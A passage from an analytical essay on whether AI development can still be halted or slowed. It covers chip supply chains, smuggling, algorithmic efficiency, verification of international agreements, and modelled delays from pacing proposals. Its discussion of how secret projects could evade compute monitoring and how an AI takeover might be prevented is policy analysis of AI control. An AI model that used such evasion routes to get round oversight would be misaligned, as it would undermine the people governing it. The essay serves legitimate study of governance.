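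The vaccine offered a large benefit and had no good substitute, so the case counts against the idea that people always pursue what is valuable. But most of the benefit would have gone to patients, many of them in poor countries, and no rival power stood to overtake the United States by vaccinating first. The same is true of most items on the list. They show that societies often forgo large benefits, sometimes foolishly, but not that a country will forgo an advantage its enemy is about to take.

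An example from Schelling has a similar limit. In the 1970s, engineers proposed generating clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling saw arms controllers and energy experts unanimously dismiss the idea without argument. Other power stations could supply the electricity, so the taboo required little sacrifice.

### How far the cases can be trusted

The cases are few, and people chose most of them to win an argument. Lovely's examples of successful restraint are as selective as the failures that Barnett and his co-authors list. Nobody has a complete list of the technologies people have tried to restrain, so nobody can calculate how often restraint succeeds. A technology that people quietly decided against leaves little trace, which makes restraint look rarer than it is, while secret programmes make it look more common. Even Yusuf's review, the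 most systematic of these sources, relies on declassified American documents and English-language writing.

Some successes may also turn out to be delays. In 1978 President Carter put off producing the neutron bomb, a small weapon that kills mainly by radiation, but President Reagan ordered it into production in 1981. *Forecasting nuclear proliferation* (2020) projects the first 74 years of nuclear history forward another 74 years and concludes that more countries will probably acquire the bomb, even if the trend is slowing.

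Such delays vary greatly in length. Carter's lasted only three years, whereas human cloning has been on hold for nearly thirty since Dolly.

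## What the chip supply chain shows about the power to halt AI

Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, and very few companies can make them. People who want a pause therefore hope that governments could control chips much as they control plutonium and enriched uranium. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but wrote in his own name, agrees in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the supply chain gives governments a lot of leverage. But he warns that the leverage weakens as algorithms improve, because a developer can then get the same result from fewer chips.

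### From lithography machine to data centre

Production of an advanced chip starts with a lithography machine, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. The factory puts the wafer through hundreds more steps. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor running. Packaging plants join the processor and the memory into one unit. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, has no chip factories and pays other companies to do all of this. Cloud companies install the chips by the tens of thousands in data centres and rent much of the capacity to AI developers.

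| Step | Main suppliers | Market share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | ASML is the only supplier |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (United States) | TSMC had about 70% of all contract chipmaking in 2025 and makes nearly all leading AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | SK Hynix had more than half in 2025 |
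| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with smaller rivals | TSMC does most of it for AI chips |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, AMD, Amazon, Huawei | Nvidia had over 80% in early 2026 |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | The five together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025 |

The figure for Nvidia's share comes from MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter from February. The share may have fallen since, because Google's own chips are selling fast. *AI chips*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 Google chips in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as 2 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that Epoch AI uses as a unit of compute.

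Ownership of data centres is getting more concentrated. The five largest owners had 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, and 71% less than two years later. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. A government that wanted to stop either company's training runs could order its suppliers to do so.

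The United States has most of the world's AI compute, and China comes a distant second. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. MUFG estimates 75% for the United States and 15% for China, while Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11%, measured by the power its chips draw. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that counts of Chinese compute are lower bounds, because they include only systems that researchers have been able to verify.

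### Why a few governments could halt training

Pause advocates conclude from this concentration that the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could together cut off the supply of new advanced chips. They also conclude that the US and Chinese governments could stop most of the training possible today, because more than four-fifths of existing compute is on their territory.

To enforce a halt, governments would have to know where the chips are. Outsiders can already estimate their number. Epoch AI does so from company accounts, disclosures and analysts' reports, as its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes. In January 2026 its count passed 15 million H100-equivalents, which need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. By May the total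 was around 20 million, according to Josh You's (2026) *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Governments able to demand the sales records of Nvidia, Broadcom and TSMC could make a much more accurate count.

They could also track each chip from the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends this over searching for secret data centres, which would probably be hard to find. Electricity use might not reveal one. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 90 days on 32,000 chips. At 700 watts each, doubled for cooling and other equipment, those chips would draw about 45 megawatts. That is a lot for one building, but a large country has many factories and ordinary data centres that use as much.

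Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that operators of large clusters report how much computation they do, first to a national agency and later to an international one as well. The hardware would eventually report directly to the international agency, so inspectors would not have to rely on the owner's word. Carlsmith mentions other technical methods, including chips that confirm their location, chips that connect only to approved partners, and records that prove what a training run involved.

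*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that checking that nobody is training a new AI is easier than checking that an existing one is not doing forbidden research. As of August 2025, the paper did not treat existing systems as obviously able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much, which made inspection simpler. Inspection has become harder since then because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and an approved data centre could run thousands of them. Until the technical methods for these checks are ready, the draft agreement would require inspectors to watch chips on site at all times or the chips' owners to switch them off.

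A country might also throw the inspectors out. Carlsmith thinks enforcing any agreement may require the threat of cyberattacks or physical attacks, and he raises the idea of building approved data centres where other countries could easily destroy them. This would make cheating less attractive but a broken agreement more dangerous.

### Installed and smuggled chips

If ASML and TSMC stopped work tomorrow, the 20 million H100-equivalents already installed would keep running. They are enough for about 600 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations. According to another estimate by You, the leading AI companies use less than half of the world's AI compute, so an order that stopped only those companies would leave more than half of it available to others.

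Cutting off new chips would still matter because the stock is growing fast. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, so each month of delay adds more chips for a later agreement to cover. But a halt that began soon would have to govern the use of existing chips from the start. Concentrated ownership would make that easier, since orders to five American companies would cover 71% of the world's AI compute.

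A halt would be harder to enforce on smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's compute. Trade records suggest that one route runs through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI notes that its estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, a practice American rules generally allow.

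660,000 H100-equivalents is equal to about 4% of the 15 million in the world at that time, too few to close the gap with American companies. But it would be enough for about 20 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. That is alarming for someone who wants a halt, even if the small share reassures those who mainly want America to stay ahead.

The best reply is that these chips got past controls that the Chinese government did not want to enforce. If China joined an agreement to halt, its police and customs officers could look for smuggled chips, and other governments could ask it to account for the missing ones. This reply fails if China's government wants to cheat, because it would already know about many of the smuggled chips and could choose not to declare them.

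### Changes to US export rules

The United States has changed its rules on which chips China may buy. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. By August it was allowing sales again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the government got 25%. Early in 2026 Nvidia was preparing those exports, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

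The controls had an effect while they lasted. During the pause in Nvidia's official sales, Huawei became the largest source of AI compute in China by rated performance, though the ratings may overstate how well its chips work in practice. The government that loosened the rules could tighten them again, but the H200s sold before then would stay in China. A halt that depends on one country's export rules could also end with a trade deal.

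### China's own chips

China could not replace the foreign supply soon. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping any EUV machines there, so Chinese factories make their best chips with older lithography that is slower and wastes more of each wafer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

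Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. IFP, an American think tank, attributes Huawei's low output to the controls on chipmaking equipment. It also expects the Chinese government to keep American chips out of critical infrastructure, which would guarantee Huawei customers even if Nvidia could sell freely.

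These percentages compare Huawei with a rival that is growing very quickly. In a halt, Nvidia would stop growing, and the number of chips Huawei made would matter more than its share. If Nvidia shipped 10 million H100-equivalents in a year, Huawei's 4% would be 400,000, enough for a dozen runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. A few Western allies could therefore keep China well behind, but they could not stop Chinese training without China's agreement.

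### Copied models and scattered training

Someone who steals a finished model does not need the chips that trained it. A cheaper method is distillation, training a model on another model's answers, which lets a developer with few chips get closer to the frontier than it could alone. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

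Open-weight models are an even easier source, because anyone can download the files. The best ones, most of them Chinese, are only months behind the best closed models. If a closed model turned out to be dangerous, governments might have less than a year before a similar model was free to download. Nobody could recall that model once people had copies.

But copying does not advance the frontier. If the leading companies stopped, imitators would soon run out of better models to copy and would have to do their own expensive training, on chips that inspectors could count. Open-weight models are therefore a strong reason to halt before dangerous capabilities appear, but weaker evidence that a halt would fail. Still, people can improve a published model with far less compute than it took to train, and inspectors would probably miss much of this work.

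Developers can also spread one training run over several sites. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers on three continents, connected over the ordinary internet. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations; 10²⁶ is nearly 1,700 times as many. Better methods could narrow that gap, and smaller sites would be harder to see from a satellite. However, spreading out the chips doesn't reduce the number a run needs. A register of chips would still show that thousands were missing, which is another reason to track chips instead of buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also considers limits on the networking equipment that connects chips, because they must exchange a lot of data during training.

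### How algorithms reduce the need for chips

Better algorithms are a more serious problem, because they reduce the number of chips a forbidden project has to hide. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders had generally guessed too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithms, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

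Several laws and proposals require special oversight for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These rules may miss frontier models, since Anthropic says it trained most of this year's Claude models with less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In the same report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the July attack on Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵.

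The best-known recent estimate of the rate of improvement comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods and data. Across three families of these models, *k* averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

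At that rate, a result that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years, a 36-fold drop. A 90-day run would then require about 900 H100s instead of 32,000. These would draw little more than a megawatt, and a project could hide them in an ordinary office building. Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold tenfold would offset only about 15 months of this progress.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to a fiftyfold gain each year. Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*. Llama 2 implies a fourfold yearly gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one. The researchers are suspicious of the second figure but cannot explain it. They also assume that algorithms help small and large runs equally, which may be wrong.

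Progress may also have sped up since they collected their data. OpenAI recently published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Cotra and Denain (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) found that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. More compute also lowers the loss, so algorithms are not necessarily improving seven times faster, but the change is a reason not to treat sixfold as an upper limit.

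Anthropic's disclosure immediately started an argument about whether compute agreements could still work. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements. The post refers to Plan A, a slowdown proposal under which developers would publish their algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them. If smaller, unmonitored clusters can also use the algorithms, publishing them helps anyone trying to evade the agreement.

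Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the strongest models may have used more, since the claim was only about "most" models. He guessed that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods found in 2026 would cut the compute needed for an equally good model about threefold, to 10²⁶. He is right that the relevant figure is the compute needed for dangerous capabilities, not for a typical new model. But that figure will also fall, so his reply doesn't remove the problem.

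### Whether algorithms would keep improving during a halt

The usual reply is that algorithmic progress also depends on chips, because researchers need them to test their ideas. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs only about $140 million. Much of the rest goes to serving customers, but the company evidently needs far more compute than its final training runs use.

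*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the rate of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes the work of AI systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the company would also have bought more research compute to keep up with its faster researchers, and that counting this brings AI's share below 50%. He concludes that the evidence supports regulations that restrict compute for research.

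If a halt cut research compute by 90% and left labour unchanged, progress would slow to 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of its former rate, and the sixfold yearly gain would become about 1.9-fold. But AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a halt would reduce labour too. If labour also fell by 90%, progress would slow to a tenth of its former rate, and the yearly gain would be about 1.2-fold. These figures are rough because they come from a simple formula fitted to a period of rapid growth.

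Small projects may also benefit less from new algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a new design makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A secret project with few chips would gain less from such a design than Anthropic or OpenAI would, and it couldn't easily discover one because its runs would be too small to show the benefit.

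Governments would find it much harder to stop algorithmic research directly. Carlsmith points out that even if the United States were confident that China was building no new data centres, it might not know whether a secret team there was working on algorithms. He thinks the surveillance needed to rule this out would itself be frightening. An agreement that allows some AI development also creates a risk of leaks. International inspectors would have to study the design of a new American system to judge whether it was safe, and Washington would assume that anything they learned would reach Beijing, where a secret project could use it.

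### How long control of chips could last

Carlsmith estimates how quickly a cheat could catch up if the leading developer stopped. He assumes, based on an older figure from 2024, that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, a project with 10% of the leader's compute would match the leader's results in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. The table repeats his calculation for other rates of progress.

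| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Operations needed in two years for a result that takes 10²⁶ now | Time to catch up with 10% of the compute | Time to catch up with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold (a halt cuts research compute and labour by 90%) | 7 × 10²⁵ | 13 years | 26 years |
| 1.9-fold (a halt cuts research compute by 90%) | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |
| 2.8-fold (Carlsmith's figure) | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
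| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues' central estimate) | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 50-fold (the top of their range) | 4 × 10²² | 7 months | 14 months |

One per cent of the compute behind a 10²⁶ run is 10²⁴ operations, which about 320 H100s could do in 90 days. Inspectors couldn't be sure of finding every group of chips that small. But the calculation assumes that the secret project gets every improvement as soon as anyone discovers it, and that matching the leader is enough to be dangerous. If governments halted while frontier models were still safe, a secret project would have to surpass those models to be dangerous. If the first dangerous model needed ten times the compute of the best existing one, that would add 15 months at sixfold progress, or 3.6 years at the 1.9-fold rate.

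Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years, and possibly quite a bit longer, that nobody was building AI able to end the world. He thinks algorithmic progress would make a pause lasting decades much harder, and perhaps impossible. That seems about right, although Anthropic's disclosure is evidence for the shorter end of his range. Governments could lengthen the time by restricting research compute as well as training, and by lowering the compute limit as algorithms improve, as *Keep the Future Human* proposes. They could also destroy chips, so that a cheat would need longer to build superintelligence.

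So a few governments have the physical means to halt frontier training for some years, which refutes the strongest form of the claim that the AI race is unstoppable. Those means are getting weaker, because each year there are more chips to find and a secret project needs fewer of them. Governments also might not agree to use them. So far the United States has used its control of chips to hold back a rival, not to slow its own companies.

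## Estimates of how much time slowdown plans would buy

Governments could use their control over AI companies and chips in many ways, from a worldwide halt to a short wait before a company uses each new model. Whether it is too late depends partly on how long these measures would delay dangerous AI. If safety researchers need five more years and the strongest measure that anyone would adopt gains five months, it is too late in practice, even though a halt is physically possible. Researchers can estimate the effect of a measure once it is in force, but their calculations don't show whether anyone will adopt it.

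People also disagree about how much time is enough. Amodei has written that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk (cited in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). MIRI wants governments to be ready to wait for decades.

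### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, aims for the longest delay. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would cover runs well below today's frontier. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalent chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

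Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed need about five years to carry out 10²⁴ operations. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed sixfold each year, after two years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 50 days. MIRI therefore wants to restrict research on general AI as well, with exceptions for narrow systems such as self-driving cars. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

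The United States and China would lead the agreement and verify each other's compliance. They would pressure countries that stayed out, starting with export controls and sanctions, and could go as far as disrupting a forbidden project. They might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that their methods worked, and there was an internationally monitored project to build the next systems.

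The draft estimates how much time weaker versions of such an agreement would buy, though it doesn't forecast how long the agreement itself would hold. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without stopping anyone else, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Superintelligence might still be some way off at that point, so the total delay could be longer. MIRI's researchers think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

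### Plan A and Plan B

The AI Futures Project would let development continue under supervision. In its scenario, Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. Companies then publish their AI research, which lets dozens of others catch up and governments see what everyone is doing. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. The two countries also deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's AI chips if the deal broke down.

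In this scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Its authors recommend the plan and predict these effects if it is adopted, but they don't expect governments to adopt it. The ten-year delay depends on both governments keeping the deal through at least two American presidential elections. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, the economy still grows extremely fast during the delay, and only 8% of Americans still have paid work.

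Lifland, a co-author of the plan, thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate either Plan A or MIRI's treaty. It would turn to Plan B only if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Under Plan B, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. The length of the delay would depend on the size of the American lead and on how well those efforts worked.

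### Measures one country could take

In August 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, proposed four measures that the US government could take without waiting for a treaty:

- a temporary pause, which it could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on running existing models
- minimum shares of compute for serving customers (perhaps 70%) and for safety research that companies must publish (perhaps 25%)
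- a rule that companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier
- a limit on each company's risk, as judged by outside assessors, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month

They would start with the pause and use only one of the next two. They consider the risk limit the best system in principle, but it needs more preparation and a competent government. Their example limit of 1% a month would also allow a risk of about 11% a year, so the limit would have to fall quickly in a long slowdown.

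In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) build on the idea of compute shares. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify it by whether it advances AI capabilities, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research. They estimate that capping such research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (the rapid progress they expect once AI automates AI research) by about a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to reach a lasting agreement.

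Under Amodei's milder proposal, a company that trained a model significantly more capable than its predecessors would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed one of its pretraining runs by at least six weeks.

Under the rule described in annawang (2026), *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the waiting period starts when the developer sends an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact model. Until the period ends, the developer can use the model only for safety testing. The developer can keep training it, however, so the rule slows the use of new models more than their creation.

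### The modelled delays

Lifland estimated the effects of Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's own steps in December 2026. The table gives his median estimates and the rougher figure from Larsen and Dean.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
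| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

Lifland's estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, which is built around the feedback loop of recursive self-improvement. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes an earlier version of the model. The delay is how much later AI reaches a milestone with the policy than without it.

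Making a company wait before using a new model buys little time because, as Gould and Bostock explain, the company continues its research with the best model it is already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They ran the same forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37.

A much simpler version of the loop gives similar results. Suppose the speed of research depends only on how capable the available AI is. For a short wait *L*, the delay is then roughly

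*L* × ln(*s*)

where *s* is how many times faster research is going at the milestone than when the policy began. If research speeds up 2.7-fold, a 14-day wait delays the milestone by 14 days. If it speeds up 7.4-fold, the delay is 28 days. The formula tends to overstate the effect of long waits, so with a 7.4-fold speed-up, a delay of one year would probably take a wait of more than six months. Amodei's proposal would allow an agency to set a wait that long, but his starting figure is far shorter.

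Delaying a single pretraining run has even less effect, because the company can spend the six weeks improving the algorithms it will use in the run. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

A compute cap has a larger effect because it slows most capabilities research immediately. Cutting capabilities research's share of compute from 64% to 15% would slow progress to about 52% of its current speed, by Greenblatt's formula above, or to about 23% if AI labour fell by as much as compute. At half speed, one year's worth of progress takes two years. Larsen and Dean's estimate of only a one-year delay therefore suggests that they expect the intelligence explosion soon. If it were further away, the same cap could delay it longer.

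In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine the two, because a cap works immediately and a lag has more effect in the long run.

### How far to trust the model

Lifland says his figures for the 60-to-90-day wait are highly uncertain and are medians of wide distributions. He also made the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's rule would cover only significantly more capable models, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

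In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a model that put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the project now assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. An error of that size would far exceed any of the estimated delays from waiting periods. The estimated delays should be more reliable than the forecast dates, though, because many errors affect the forecasts with and without the policy in the same way.

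The feedback loop itself is also in dispute. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that AI's work on improving AI will lead to an intelligence explosion. If he is right, *s* stays small and waiting periods buy even less time, but people also have more time to begin with.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a separate model, which suggests that restricting compute could have a large effect. The model forecasts an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the system can complete half the time. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons, so a dangerous time horizon that was two years away would become four years away. The paper tests part of its theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and finds that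 time horizons rose with training compute roughly as predicted. This supports the link between compute and capability, but it is weaker evidence about how much a compute slowdown would slow the discovery of better algorithms.

### Carlsmith on restraint

Carlsmith thinks that AI developers need progress in safety, good estimates of risk, and the ability to hold AI back when safety requires it. He criticises people who accept that survival might require a slowdown but oppose preparing for one, writing that their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in scenarios where a slowdown is necessary.

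He argues most strongly for "building the brakes", which means giving governments and companies the option to slow down if the evidence of danger gets stronger. Under IFP's similar proposal for pacing, companies would shift compute and staff away from automated AI research only if that research passed a specified risk threshold. People who doubt the danger can more easily accept a conditional rule like this, but it works only if people notice the danger in time. MIRI wants to stop earlier because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous.

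Carlsmith also distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves the next step once it is safe enough. Red-lighting is easier to design because it avoids the risk of leaks from letting international inspectors study new systems. Governments could halt first and work out the approval process later, but if the halt could last only a few years, they would need that process quickly.

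He is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation, but less so than about international agreements. He also thinks political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that governments have made efforts on this scale before when they wanted something badly enough.

His greatest worry is that international restraint would concentrate power, because a system for approving AI tends to give a few actors control of its development. Restraint could also give authoritarian governments an advantage, and a badly designed law could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.

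MIRI replies that the present race concentrates power more, since between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. That is a good argument against racing, but a treaty could still concentrate power dangerously. Governments would have to monitor researchers and data centres for as long as the halt lasted, perhaps for decades, and might keep those powers afterwards. MIRI suggests narrow authority, shared control and transparency as safeguards. Plan A goes further by spreading advanced AI among dozens of companies, although some critics think a few companies would be easier to regulate.

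### The case that a pause would backfire

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, published the best-known version of this argument in 2023. She thought a worldwide pause was very unlikely and would be harmful even if governments achieved it.

Belrose argued that alignment researchers need capable models to study. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, she wrote, they had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and spent their time on theory, much of which turned out to be useless or misleading. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions. She also argued that if only some countries paused, development would move to the others, and that when the pause ended, companies could quickly exploit the chips and ideas that had built up in the meantime, known as an overhang. A worldwide pause, in her view, would probably need a global authority strong enough to become a permanent tyranny.

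Her argument about research was stronger in 2023 than it is now. If development halted today, researchers could spend years studying models far more capable than GPT-3. But if the most serious alignment problems appear only in systems more capable than today's, a halt might still prevent researchers from studying them. Plan A proposes letting capabilities rise slowly to avoid this. MIRI thinks it would be reckless to rely on more advanced AI to solve alignment, because those systems might be unable to solve it or unsafe to use.

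An overhang could cancel out a pause completely. Suppose dangerous AI is four years away, governments pause development now for two years, and progress then runs at twice its old speed. Dangerous AI still arrives in four years, and the progress leading up to it is more abrupt. If progress resumes at one and a half times its old speed, the pause delays dangerous AI by eight months.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept that almost every slowdown creates an overhang. For example, a compute cap leaves a company with chips it can switch back to research, and a waiting period leaves it with stronger models it has not yet used. They argue that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained. Governments could also lift the limits gradually or keep them permanently. This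 is a good answer for a lasting agreement, but a weaker one for a short pause that ends because political support has collapsed, since nobody may then be able to control how development resumes.

Leicht (2026) makes a newer and narrower version of the objection in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. He thinks halting and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder, but he is open to pacing, which lets governments adjust the speed of development.

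Supporters of an American slowdown respond to the fear that it would let China win by arguing that it would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to copy and fewer algorithms to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. That advantage would survive a modest slowdown if export controls held, but the controls have already loosened.

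Belrose's fear of tyranny depends heavily on her estimates. She put the risk of misalignment causing extinction or a similar catastrophe at 1% to 2%, and the risk of tyranny at 30% to 40% if a worldwide pause worked. She did not derive either figure from a model. If both are right, a pause is far more dangerous than the misalignment it is meant to prevent. Kokotajlo thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI if the race continues, so he could accept her estimate for tyranny and still prefer a pause. The risk of tyranny would also probably be lower under a treaty with inspections than under a world government with an army.

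### What the estimates imply for each side

Most of these estimates come from people who want a slowdown and so have reason to exaggerate what one could achieve. That makes their low figures for waiting periods more believable. But they also have some reason to make Amodei's proposal look weak, since they prefer stronger measures. Gould and Bostock used the same model, so their work is not an independent check. The estimate of a one-year delay from a compute cap deserves more suspicion, because Larsen and Dean designed the cap themselves and describe the estimate as rough.

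People who think it is too late can fairly point out that Anthropic's own measures would delay dangerous AI by a few weeks at most. If companies and governments do nothing stronger, safety researchers will gain very little time. But that depends on what they choose to do, and the same group estimates that the US government could gain about a year by imposing a rule on its own companies. A delay of that length is within the range that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

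A one-year American slowdown would be hard to achieve because it is twice as long as MIRI's estimate of the American lead over China. The United States would lose that lead unless Chinese progress also slowed. If Lifland is right that safety will take many years, the United States would almost certainly need an agreement with China.

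## Sudden political reversals as evidence

In late 2026 an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI looked unlikely. People who conclude from this that it is too late assume that politics will stay roughly as it is. But governments have sometimes abandoned a policy within months of defending it, to the surprise of almost everyone involved. Social scientists can partly explain why this happens.

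### Thresholds

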